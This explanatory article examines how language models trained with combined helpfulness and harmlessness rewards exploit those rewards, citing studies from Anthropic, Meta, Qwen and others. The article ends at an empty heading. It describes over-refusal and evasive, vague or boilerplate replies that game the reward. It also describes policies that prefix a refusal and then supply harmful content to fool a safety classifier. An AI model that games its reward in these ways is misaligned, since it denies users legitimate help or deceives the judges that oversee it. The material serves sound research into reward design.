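# How language models exploit combined helpfulness and harmlessness rewards

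## What are the two reward signals, and how are they combined?

Chat assistants start out as language models that predict text, and developers then train them further to give replies that people want. In much of this further training, a separate model scores each reply, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. Several large developers use two scores, one for helpfulness, which rates how well a reply serves the user, and one for harmlessness, which is higher for safer replies. Training needs a single reward, so a formula called the combination rule merges the two scores.

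A model can raise its combined reward without becoming both helpful and harmless. For instance, it may refuse nearly every request, or word a dangerous answer so that it still scores well on safety. Whether this happens depends partly on how developers produce the two scores and partly on the formula that combines them.

### Training from human feedback

The scores come from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between replies and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the language model write new replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise the scores. The language model being trained is called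 the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. RLHF is now only one part of post-training, which Lambert says also includes instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The preferences are usually comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check for recent changes. The person prefers the second reply, and that choice becomes one data point. In some pipelines, another language model makes the choice instead.

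To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of reply A winning against reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers often build the reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number.

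Liu and colleagues point out that such data determine only the differences between scores. If every reply's score rose by ten points, the formula would predict the same choices. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. This doesn't matter when developers only rank replies, but it becomes a problem when they want to call every reply below a certain score unsafe.

In the last step the policy earns the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting:

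training reward = r(reply) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. It is zero when the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Developers add the penalty because a reward model is reliable mainly on replies like those it was trained on, and a policy that moves far from its starting point can produce replies that score well for reasons other than their quality.

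The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a reply's probability relative to another reply by about 22,000. Real training stops short of this optimum, but small, consistent differences in reward can still change the model's behaviour.

It is less clear how much the penalty protects in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) set its weight at 0.001. The divergence in those runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically came to less than a tenth of a point, and the researchers thought it might be wholly unnecessary. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) used weights of 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones, and its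 developers found that the penalty helped keep training stable and guard against inflated scores.

Studies of joint rewards mostly use two algorithms to adjust the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples replies, uses an additional network to estimate how much better each one scored than expected, and moves the policy towards the better ones in steps of limited size. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the additional network.

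### Why developers separate the two scores

RLHF does not require two scorers, and Bai and colleagues used one, but they collected two kinds of data. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the more helpful reply. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the less preferred one. The researchers trained preference models, their term for reward models, on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons.

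At the two ends of that range, a preference model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing relevant would pick the right reply half the time, so these models must have learned something that led them to the wrong one. The likely explanation is that the reply that does what the user asked tends to win in the helpfulness data and lose in the harmlessness data.

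A scorer that learns from both kinds of data therefore has to identify the type of prompt before it can rank two replies. Bai and colleagues suggest that their mixed models may in effect classify the data first and then score it accordingly. Larger models did this better. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness data tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by only 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion.

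That trend is a fair argument against separate scorers, because one big scorer might be enough if the conflict shrinks as scorers grow. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, offer some evidence on the other side. They trained 54 reward models on the same Anthropic data, some on the helpful part, some on the harmless part and some on both. One of their tests came from XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe requests that sound alarming ("should respond") and unsafe ones ("should refuse"). The harmless-only scorers made the right choice in 98.7% of the should-refuse cases and 5.8% of the should-respond cases. The helpful-only scorers managed 11.5% and 91.4%, and the mixed scorers 86.1% and 63.9%. The mixed scorers avoided the specialists' very low scores but fell well short of each specialist on the prompts that specialist handled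 best, and the larger loss was on safe requests.

Tanwar and Atanasova also examined the scorers' neurons and found that about half of those that mattered most for one aim also mattered for the other. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed scorer, activity from the helpful scorer and activity from the harmless scorer tended to push its judgements in opposite directions. So the two aims seem to compete for the same neurons. But these scorers were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues had already found that small scorers suffer most from mixed data. Neither result settles how a large current model would do with such data. Tanwar and Atanasova also trained no policy, so their figures describe only the scorers.

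Meta used two scorers in *Llama 2* because a single scorer would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better reply, and dividing the work makes each task easier. The safety scorer's training mix still included 10% helpfulness data, because this improved its accuracy on pairs in which both replies were safe. On Meta's own safety comparisons, the safety scorer was only slightly more accurate than the helpfulness scorer, at 64.5% against 62.8%. The gap was wider on the helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness scorer was right 63.2% of the time and the safety scorer 56.2%.

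Using two signals also means that annotators don't have to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators judge the two separately. Suppose a user asks for help in becoming a serial killer. A detailed plan would be more helpful, but a refusal would be less harmful. An annotator who must pick a single winner has to decide how to weigh the help against the harm, and another annotator may decide differently. Asking two questions leaves that decision to the developers, who make it later in the combination rule, where they can inspect and change it.

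*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that separating the two rewards improves the trained policy. Its method used a moderation tool's harm ratings as the reward on harmful prompts and a general preference model on harmless ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than using one preference model for every prompt. However, each reply receives only one of the two content scores, depending on its prompt, and most of the rules below need both.

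### The combination rules

In the table, h is the helpfulness score, s is the harmlessness score, and c is the output of a cost model. A cost model is a harmlessness scorer with its sign reversed, so higher values mean more harmful, and the limit is a fixed value, often zero. The other letters are numbers that the developers choose, except λ, which the training procedure adjusts during training. The last column gives the easiest way to earn reward under each rule without doing what the developers intended.

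| Rule | Reward for one reply | What it makes cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w·h + (1 − w)·s | Paying for a loss on one score with a gain on the other |
| Gate | s if s is below t, otherwise h | Landing just above the threshold t |
| Constraint with a multiplier | h − λ·c, where λ rises while the average c is over the limit | Offsetting some harmful replies with many very safe ones |
| Product | h·s, with both scores between 0 and 1 | A mild violation that brings much more help |
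| Tiered penalties | min(−a, h) if unsafe; min(−b, h) if a refusal; otherwise h (with a > b > 0) | A vague reply that does not count as a refusal |

Developers have trained policies with two scorers under each of these rules. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses a plain weighted sum of two Bradley-Terry scorers and varies the weight to trade one aim against the other. Meta used a gate for *Llama 2*, and Dai and colleagues used a constraint. OpenAI used the product of the two scores in training GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen team used the tiered penalties, which are described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

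An invented case shows how much the choice matters. A user asks a chemistry question that has both innocent and dangerous uses, and the policy can give three replies. The full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. A partial answer that leaves out the risky details scores 0.6 and 0.9, and a refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0. Suppose a careful person would agree with all six scores.

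With equal weights, a weighted sum favours the partial answer, which scores 0.75 against 0.70 for the full answer and 0.55 for the refusal. If the weight on helpfulness is cut to 0.1, the refusal wins with 0.91 against 0.87 for the partial answer. A harmlessness gate at 0.4 lets all three replies through and then ranks them by helpfulness alone, so the full answer wins easily. Multiplying the two scores favours the partial answer again, at 0.54 against 0.45 for the full answer. The scorers are the same in all four cases, so changing only the formula can change which reply a policy would drift towards during training.

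The combination rules also differ in which properties of the scores matter. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, but a weighted sum doesn't need one, because adding a constant to every harmlessness score raises all replies equally and leaves their order unchanged. The spread does matter for a sum, since a score that ranges over twenty points will outweigh one that ranges over two. The zero point matters a great deal for a gate, because shifting the scores moves replies across the threshold, and it also matters for a product. Developers who use a gate or a product therefore need scores with a fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues got theirs by having annotators also label each reply as safe or harmful, and by training the cost model to score harmful replies above zero and safe ones below. Yuan and colleagues defined both of their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where a harmlessness score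 of 0 means a severe or definite violation.

Ideally, the constraint would hold for every reply, but Dai and colleagues found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The average can stay within the limit even when single replies far exceed it. Several later methods use stricter constraints. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that replaces the limit on the average with a probabilistic guarantee at high confidence, and another that puts a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

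### Specification failures and scoring errors

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without a matching gain in what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between the true value of a reply, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy used in training instead. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual replies that were rare in the scorer's training data, and for these replies the proxy can keep rising while the true value falls.

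Bai and colleagues showed this gap with their single mixed scorer. They split their comparison data in half and trained one preference model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and used the other only to check the results. The two models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the other. By then, part of the policy's improvement came from learning to produce responses that this particular model overrated. This check is lenient because two models trained on similar data may make the same errors.

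A joint reward can fail in two ways. One is a specification failure, in which the scorers rate the reply correctly but the combination rule rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Reasonable scorers might give a clear warning 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness, and a flat refusal 0.1 and 1.0. But if the rule weights harmlessness twenty times as heavily as helpfulness, the refusal totals 20.1 and the warning 19.9, so training will favour the refusal.

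A scoring error occurs when a scorer misjudges the reply. For example, a harmlessness scorer trained mostly on obvious examples might give 0.95 to an answer that opens with a safety notice and then gives working instructions for making a poison. Every rule in the table would then reward that answer, because the rules use only the scores.

The two problems need different remedies. A better scorer would not help the user with the cleaning products, since the scores were already right, and new weights would do little about the poison. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, hints at the same division when it defines reward hacking as the exploitation of "omissions or artifacts". Omissions are qualities that the reward leaves out, and artifacts are quirks that it wrongly credits.

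Some cases are hard to classify. If annotators only judge which reply is more harmful, a scorer that accurately learns their judgments will give an empty refusal top marks, because nobody asked them whether a better safe reply existed. It makes more sense to count this as a specification failure, since more data of the same kind would only reinforce the same scoring.

Four failures recur in the research on joint rewards. First, evasive answers, which refuse, deflect or stay vague when a better safe reply exists, can pass as harmless and receive most of the available reward. Second, refusals can score higher than useful answers because the two scores use different scales, which leads the model to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Third, if the rule for combining the scores uses a threshold, some harmful replies can be classed as safe and receive the full helpfulness reward. Fourth,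 a harm score that was accurate when training began can lose accuracy as the policy changes, because the scorer is rating replies unlike those it was trained on (distribution shift).

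## Why do evasive and vague answers score so well?

A reply with almost no content can do almost no harm. "I can't help with that" is as safe a response to a question about tax or gardening as it is to one about explosives. Unless another part of the reward penalizes it, a policy can get close to the full harmlessness score by giving this one reply to every prompt.

A stock refusal is also easy to learn. To answer a risky question well, a policy has to infer what the user may legitimately need, draw on knowledge of the subject, and leave out the dangerous parts, and the result differs for every prompt. Refusing only requires detecting that the prompt looks risky. Because the same few words earn reward on thousands of prompts, each successful refusal in training makes refusals more likely on other prompts too. Training on a good answer about medication helps much less with a question about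 locks.

Refusals are also rated safe more reliably than careful answers. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to replies it rates safe and 0 to the rest, and that careful answers to borderline questions pass 90% of the time, because some include a detail the scorer marks down, while refusals pass 99.9% of the time. The policy can't predict which details will fail, so careful answers earn 0.9 on average and refusals earn 0.999. If only harmlessness is rewarded, training will favour refusals, even if all the failed answers were actually harmless.

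### Anthropic's early assistants

Bai and colleagues ran into this problem early in their 2022 project. Many of their policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help. This advice was harmless, but it greatly limited how useful the models were.

Bai and colleagues used a single preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, so they separated the two aims by prompt. They tracked the scores of a 52-billion-parameter policy on two sets of held-out prompts, ordinary requests for help and attempts to provoke the model. Its scores on the provocations climbed into the upper tail of the scores that the preference model gave to the harmlessness comparisons, while its scores on the ordinary requests stayed well within the usual range. They concluded that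 they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and expected such a model to be very hard to provoke and not very helpful.

The preference model is less reliable at the high scores where a policy ends up, because its training data contains few replies that good. When both replies in a pair scored highly, it picked the better one less often. So it was least able to tell a stock refusal from something better at the point where the policy's training depended on that distinction.

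The way Bai and colleagues collected the data made this worse. When crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, they picked the more harmful reply at each step, so the conversations became more harmful. This was a good way to find weaknesses, but after the first turn the data contained few examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Such a reply might explain to a user who wants to hurt a colleague why that would be harmful, and try to talk them out of it. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator", but a policy had almost no way to learn this from their data. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much, since a bare refusal already counted as the least harmful reply.

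The preference models did not favour refusals on every prompt. The researchers also tested them on hand-written pairs of replies. In a pair about how US presidential elections work, one reply apologised and said it didn't know, while the other gave a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The preference models strongly favoured the fluent reply, although the researchers considered the honest one better. Evasion apparently scored well on prompts that looked hostile but poorly on those that looked like ordinary requests. This would explain why evasiveness appeared on *remotely* sensitive questions, where a policy could easily mistake one kind of prompt for the other.

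Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This makes prompts that favour refusal less frequent in training, but doesn't change how replies to them are scored. As a fuller remedy, they proposed having crowdworkers choose the best reply instead of the worst. In early versions of the work, however, some workers were confused by having to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful response.

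Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) blamed the crowdworkers' choices, which had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs. The earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable query it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The new method replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of a language model, which compared pairs of replies using short written principles. The researchers combined these comparisons with human comparisons for helpfulness and again trained a single preference model on both.

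They also changed the instructions for the people who tested the finished models. If two replies were similarly harmless, testers were to choose the more thoughtful and transparent one over the more evasive one. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their results. Under the new instructions, the harmlessness rating of an assistant trained the old way, with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, fell late in training. The researchers suspected that its replies to provocations were growing more evasive.

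A second measurement supports them. They had a separate model rate the harmfulness of replies on a scale from 0 to 4, using 64 test prompts with 256 replies each, and by this measure the same assistant kept getting less harmful. The replies grew safer while their rating for harmlessness dropped, and the obvious difference is that only the human testers had instructions to mark evasion down. (The researchers had also switched to a different crowdwork company since the first project. That muddies comparisons with the older ratings, but not the decline within this one.)

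The assistant that learned from written principles was virtually never evasive. But with too much training, some of its replies became overly harsh, and most of its replies to provocations could end up including boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Removing the reward for evasive replies had left room for another kind of empty reply. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, used 16 principles instead of one, and made the training labels less confident. These changes seemed to help, though the researchers judged this by reading samples and did not measure it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that learn which questions about images to answer, listing over-refusal and the collapse of replies into templates among the main forms of hacking.

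### What happens when only safety earns reward

Those accounts rely on ratings and researchers' impressions. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has the clearest numbers. The Qwen team used two different rewards to train Qwen3-4B, a model that can either answer directly or write out its thinking first.

The guard-only reward used one scorer, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard, which labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe:

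r = 1 if both the thinking and the final answer are safe  
r = 0 otherwise

A controversial label therefore earned nothing. The hybrid reward, which uses the tiered penalties from the earlier table, added a preference model to supply the helpfulness score h:

r = min(−10, h) if the thinking or the answer is unsafe  
r = min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal  
r = h otherwise

Under this rule, even a polite refusal earns at most −5, and an unsafe reply earns at most −10. Qwen3Guard supplied both the refusal and safety labels.

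Every training prompt was harmful, so the guard-only policy could refuse everything without penalty. The team sampled eight replies to each prompt and kept only the prompts that drew both safe and unsafe replies, which left 13,700 for training with thinking and 6,700 without it.

The team graded the policies with two judges other than the classifier used to train them. These were WildGuard, a safety classifier that also detects refusals, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model. The last column below gives the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of general requests.

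| Mode | Policy | Refusals | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | Before training | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| No thinking | Guard-only | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 8.5% |
| No thinking | Hybrid | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% | 10.7% |
| Thinking | Before training | 6.5% | 59.0% | 43.8% | 13.7% |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 95.2% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 11.7% |
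| Thinking | Hybrid | 6.2% | 97.4% | 83.4% | 16.6% |

The guard-only policy reached nearly perfect safety by refusing nearly everything in the test. This would have been hard to detect from other benchmarks. With thinking turned off, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 19.1% to 19.5%, and its win rate on general requests fell by only one point.

The 96.6% refusal rate counts refusals of harmful prompts as well as over-refusals. Of the 2,210 test prompts, 2,000 were harmful and only 210 were benign, so a policy that refused every harmful prompt and answered every benign one would have a refusal rate of 90.5%. The reported rate is higher than that. If it covers the whole test set and WildGuard identified refusals correctly, the policy refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 benign ones, or nearly two thirds of the benign prompts. The same calculation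 for the thinking mode gives about half. These are lower bounds and depend on both assumptions, but they suggest that the policy had learned to refuse more or less regardless of the request.

The hybrid policy did much better, but the size of the improvement depends on the judge. It refused so rarely that it must have given some other kind of reply to at least 1,880 harmful prompts. WildGuard rated 98.1% of its replies safe, while Qwen3-235B rated only 86.5% safe. The judges almost agreed about the guard-only policy because refusals are easy to judge. When a policy engages with harmful prompts, its rating depends on how much detail the judge allows, and Qwen3-235B was also the stricter judge before any training. The hybrid reward clearly removed the blanket refusals, but it may have let through more unsafe replies than the WildGuard figure suggests.

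The guard-only reward may also have encouraged refusals by scoring the thinking as well as the answer. A policy could lose the whole reward for reasoning through a dangerous interpretation, even if it then answered safely. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes reasoning models that tend to avoid unsafe interpretations altogether and default to refusing, and argues that a single reward for the whole process is a poor way to teach them more nuanced behavior. The Qwen team didn't isolate the effect of scoring the thinking, and in their results the refusal rate was just as extreme without thinking.

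### Adding harmless prompts to the training

A refusal habit can spread to clearly harmless requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, trained a small defence policy to write a short prefix for the user's prompt, which a larger, unchanged model then answers. In one version, the defence policy trained only on adversarial prompts, and its reward was a single safety verdict on the larger model's answer: 1 for safe, ½ for controversial and 0 for unsafe.

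The researchers then gave this version a school arithmetic problem about children chasing an ice cream truck. The defence policy wrote a prefix warning that the prompt was an attempt to get around safety filters and telling the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to refuse, which it did. Without the prefix, the larger model got the right answer, 25. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. Still, it shows that when refusals of harmless prompts are never penalised, a defence policy can cause a refusal even where there is no real risk.

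Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to add 1,000 arithmetic problems to the training. On these, a wrong answer earned nothing and a correct one earned

0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − length of answer / maximum length)

The researchers had chosen problems that the larger model solved in all 16 attempts, so that any failure would probably be caused by the prefix. But then nearly every answer in a group would earn the same reward, and GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group. The length term created some differences by rewarding shorter answers. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* also recommends mixing harmless and ambiguous prompts into safety training, for the same reason.

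Including harmless prompts in training doesn't always solve the problem, however. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train two policies, one from Llama-3.1-8B and one from Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training set, and the rest were borderline or ordinary requests. The rewards came from a commercial safety judge called Jev. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the estimated probability of harm. For all other prompts, it was one minus the estimated probability that the reply declined or deflected the request.

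Refusing carried a penalty on 60% of the training prompts. The researchers then tested the policies on a benchmark of safe requests that sound dangerous. Llama's refusal rate fell from 28.7% to 25.6% in one run and 15.7% in the other, but Qwen's rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%. Lee and colleagues list over-refusal on borderline prompts as an open issue. Their results suggest that penalizing refusals of harmless prompts works only to the extent that the policy can recognize those prompts, which is hardest when requests are borderline.

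### When the scorer rewards the wording

In most of these cases, the safety scorer correctly rated refusals as harmless. These were specification failures, because the reward required nothing beyond harmlessness. Refusals can also score well through a scoring error, if a scorer treats their wording as evidence of safety.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for the cause in safety classifiers' training data. WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A classifier can do well on such data by treating refusal language as a sign of safety. To test for this, the researchers added a refusal sentence to harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. For 37.7% of the harmful test replies, at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict to unharmful. Three control sentences that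 contained no refusal did so for 0.7%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was much less affected by the refusal sentences, at 6.0%.

Feng and colleagues did not train a policy, but Lee and colleagues did, using WildGuard as the reward. In both of their runs, one outside judge found that a growing share of replies to harmful prompts were harmful even though WildGuard had confidently passed them. The increase was statistically significant in one run, where the share rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the replies behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A second outside judge found no such increase, and nobody checked these replies by hand, so the result is only a warning sign.

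Better data may help. Another dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which explain the harm, offer other help or redirect the conversation. Feng and colleagues tested two classifiers from this family, and refusal sentences fooled them about 5% of the time, close to the rate for the control sentences. That is only two classifiers, and they differ from WildGuard in other ways too. But the replies Aegis2 adds closely resemble the ones Bai and colleagues found missing from their own data.

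### Refusals are easier to count than vague answers

An answer can be evasive without refusing. Suppose someone asks whether they can drink wine with a common painkiller. A policy might reply that medicines affect people differently, that mixing substances can carry risks, and that a professional can advise them. This reply is polite and harmless, but the user learns nothing from it. A refusal detector could easily fail to flag it, and the hybrid reward would then impose no cap, so only the helpfulness score would count against it.

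Researchers have measured outright refusals many times, because a classifier can label them, but none of the training studies above reports how often its policy gave vague answers that were not refusals. The therapy replies of 2022 were probably vague answers of this kind, but Bai and colleagues described them without counting them. The human ratings in *Constitutional AI* penalised all evasiveness and don't separate canned refusals from vague answers.

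Lee and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. After their basic training, Llama refused slightly fewer of the safe prompts in XSTest, at 6.0% and 7.2% in the two runs against 8.0% originally. But its answers to ordinary instructions got worse, which the refusal rate alone would not have shown. When another model compared them with the original Llama's answers, it preferred the trained model's only 22.7% and 34.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When the researchers added a helpfulness score on ordinary and borderline prompts, the win rates rose to 59.4% and 53.2%. They didn't establish that the poor answers were vague, and the answers may have had other faults.

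Vagueness is harder to measure partly because it is sometimes the right choice. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of queries and replies. Replies that gave general information without actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The study also tested existing models, without training any, and found that nine language models rarely replied this way and six reward models undervalued such replies. A general answer may be the best one available for a question about making explosives, but an equally general answer to the question about wine is useless. Counting hedges and disclaimers therefore won't identify evasion, because a judge has to know what a better safe reply would have contained.

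### When is a refusal an exploit?

Refusing is often correct. If someone asks for working instructions for a nerve agent, a short refusal is a good reply, and the reward should favour it over the instructions. Before training, WildGuard classified about a third of Qwen3-4B's replies as unsafe, so a large rise in refusals on harmful prompts did not by itself show that anything had gone wrong.

A refusal is an exploit when a better safe reply is available and the reward scores the refusal at least as highly. Refusing is the right answer when no better safe reply is available. If one is available and scores higher than the refusal, the policy has made a mistake that further training should correct.

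By this standard the arithmetic case is clear, since the correct answer was safe and the reward on adversarial prompts was no higher for giving it. The guard-only policy's refusals of benign prompts count too, because a safe answer and a refusal both earned 1. Its refusals of harmful prompts are mixed. The hybrid policy evidently found safe replies other than refusals for some of these prompts, but the second judge's lower rating is a reason not to assume that such replies always exist. The therapy advice would have been sensible for someone in serious distress but was evasive for someone who was merely annoyed.

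People will disagree about which safe reply is better, so developers have to decide, and they can do this in the instructions to the judge. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on reward models that write out their judgements, gives a safety reviewer instructions that include the line "Refusing is not automatically safer". The reviewer is to look at what a reply delivers, count the refusal of a harmless request that sounds alarming as a genuine failure, and bear in mind that specific detail can itself be the harm. Developers can also reward safe partial help directly, as OpenAI does with the safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe.

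The hybrid reward caps every refusal at −5, including correct ones. A policy can escape the cap by explaining its objection or suggesting something else, but only if Qwen3Guard doesn't label that reply a refusal. On one benchmark, about 17% of the replies Qwen3Guard labelled refusals were not refusals according to the reference labels, so some thoughtful redirections may have received the same penalty as "I can't answer that". Lee and colleagues avoided penalising correct refusals by applying their penalty only to harmless prompts, which requires developers to sort the prompts correctly before training.

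## When does a refusal outscore a useful answer?

Most of the refusals described so far earned reward because the reward didn't measure helpfulness. A refusal can also win when the reward includes a helpfulness score, if the harmlessness score varies so widely that it outweighs the helpfulness score, or if the helpfulness scorer itself rates the refusal above the answer. Rescaling the scores can correct an imbalance between them, but it can't make the answer win when both scores are higher for the refusal.

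In an invented example, a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. A useful answer scores 2.0 for helpfulness and 1.0 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0.5 and 4.0. Both rankings are correct, since the answer is more helpful and the refusal is safer. But the raw scores add up to 4.5 for the refusal and 3.0 for the answer, so training favours the refusal.

### What a point of reward means

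Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply's lead in score determines the probability that people would choose it. The refusal's 3-point lead in harmlessness means people would pick it as the less harmful reply about 95% of the time. The answer's 1.5-point lead in helpfulness means they would find it more helpful about 82% of the time. The size of a lead therefore measures how predictable people's choices are, not how much the difference matters to them. Nearly everyone might agree that refusing is safer than discussing insecticide and still think the extra safety matters very little.

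The spread of a scorer's outputs also depends on its training data. Tanwar and Atanasova compared their reward models on pairs that the mixed scorers still ranked correctly, and found that the mixed scorers' outputs were closer to zero than the specialists'. Two scorers can therefore rank every pair the same way but have very different effects on a summed reward.

The data leave the zero point open as well, and they do so separately for each prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that a scorer r(x, y), for prompt x and reply y, fits the comparisons exactly as well after this change:

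r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

Here C(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. People compare two replies to the same prompt, so the data contain no comparisons between a reply about wasps and a reply about tax.

When the helpfulness and harmlessness scores are summed, adding the same constant to every harmlessness score doesn't change the gap between two responses. For example, lowering both harmlessness scores by 2 reduces the refusal's total from 4.5 to 2.5 and the useful answer's from 3.0 to 1.0, so the refusal still leads by 1.5. The constant also cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward.

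With a gate, however, lowering both harmlessness scores by 2 can change which reply wins, even though the scorer still predicts the same choices. If the threshold is 0, both replies initially pass and get their helpfulness scores as rewards, so the answer wins by 2.0 to 0.5. After the reduction, the answer's harmlessness score is −1.0, so it fails the gate and gets −1.0 as its reward. The refusal still passes and wins with 0.5.

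Multiplying the scores has the same weakness. Both raw products here equal 2.0. If both harmlessness scores rise by 1, the answer scores higher, 4.0 to 2.5, but if both helpfulness scores rise by 1, the refusal scores higher, 6.0 to 3.0. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a single correction for the whole scorer won't fix this. The same threshold may be strict on medical questions and lax on questions about locks. Developers need either absolute labels, like those of Dai and colleagues, or a reference reply for each prompt.

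### Why one weight may not be enough

In the wasp example, putting more weight on helpfulness can make the useful answer outscore the refusal. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the answer scores higher whenever w is above two thirds. A common way to set the weights is to divide each score by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, the answer scores 2.33 and the refusal scores 1.83.

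Suppose another user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog. Working instructions score 3.0 for helpfulness and −1.0 for harmlessness, and a refusal again scores 0.5 and 4.0. The refusal should win here, but it does so only if w is *below* two thirds, so no single weight gives the right result for both prompts.

| Combination | Useful answer (wasps) | Refusal (either prompt) | Harmful instructions (dog) |
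|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 3.00 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| Sum after dividing by spreads of 1 and 3 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 2.67 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −0.44 | −0.49 | −1.36 |

The last row uses the method that Wang and colleagues propose. The sigmoid function, σ(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r)), turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and the method adds the logarithms of these numbers. The logarithm rises steeply when the score is low and levels off when the score is high. Raising harmlessness from −1 to 1 adds 1.00 to the total, but raising it from 1 to 4 adds only 0.30. The refusal therefore gains little from being extremely safe, while the instructions lose a lot for being unsafe.

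Adding logarithms gives the logarithm of a product. That product is σ(2.0) × σ(1.0) ≈ 0.64 for the answer and σ(0.5) × σ(4.0) ≈ 0.61 for the refusal. The rule is therefore in the same family as the product reward that OpenAI later used for GPT-5.

### Log-sigmoid rewards

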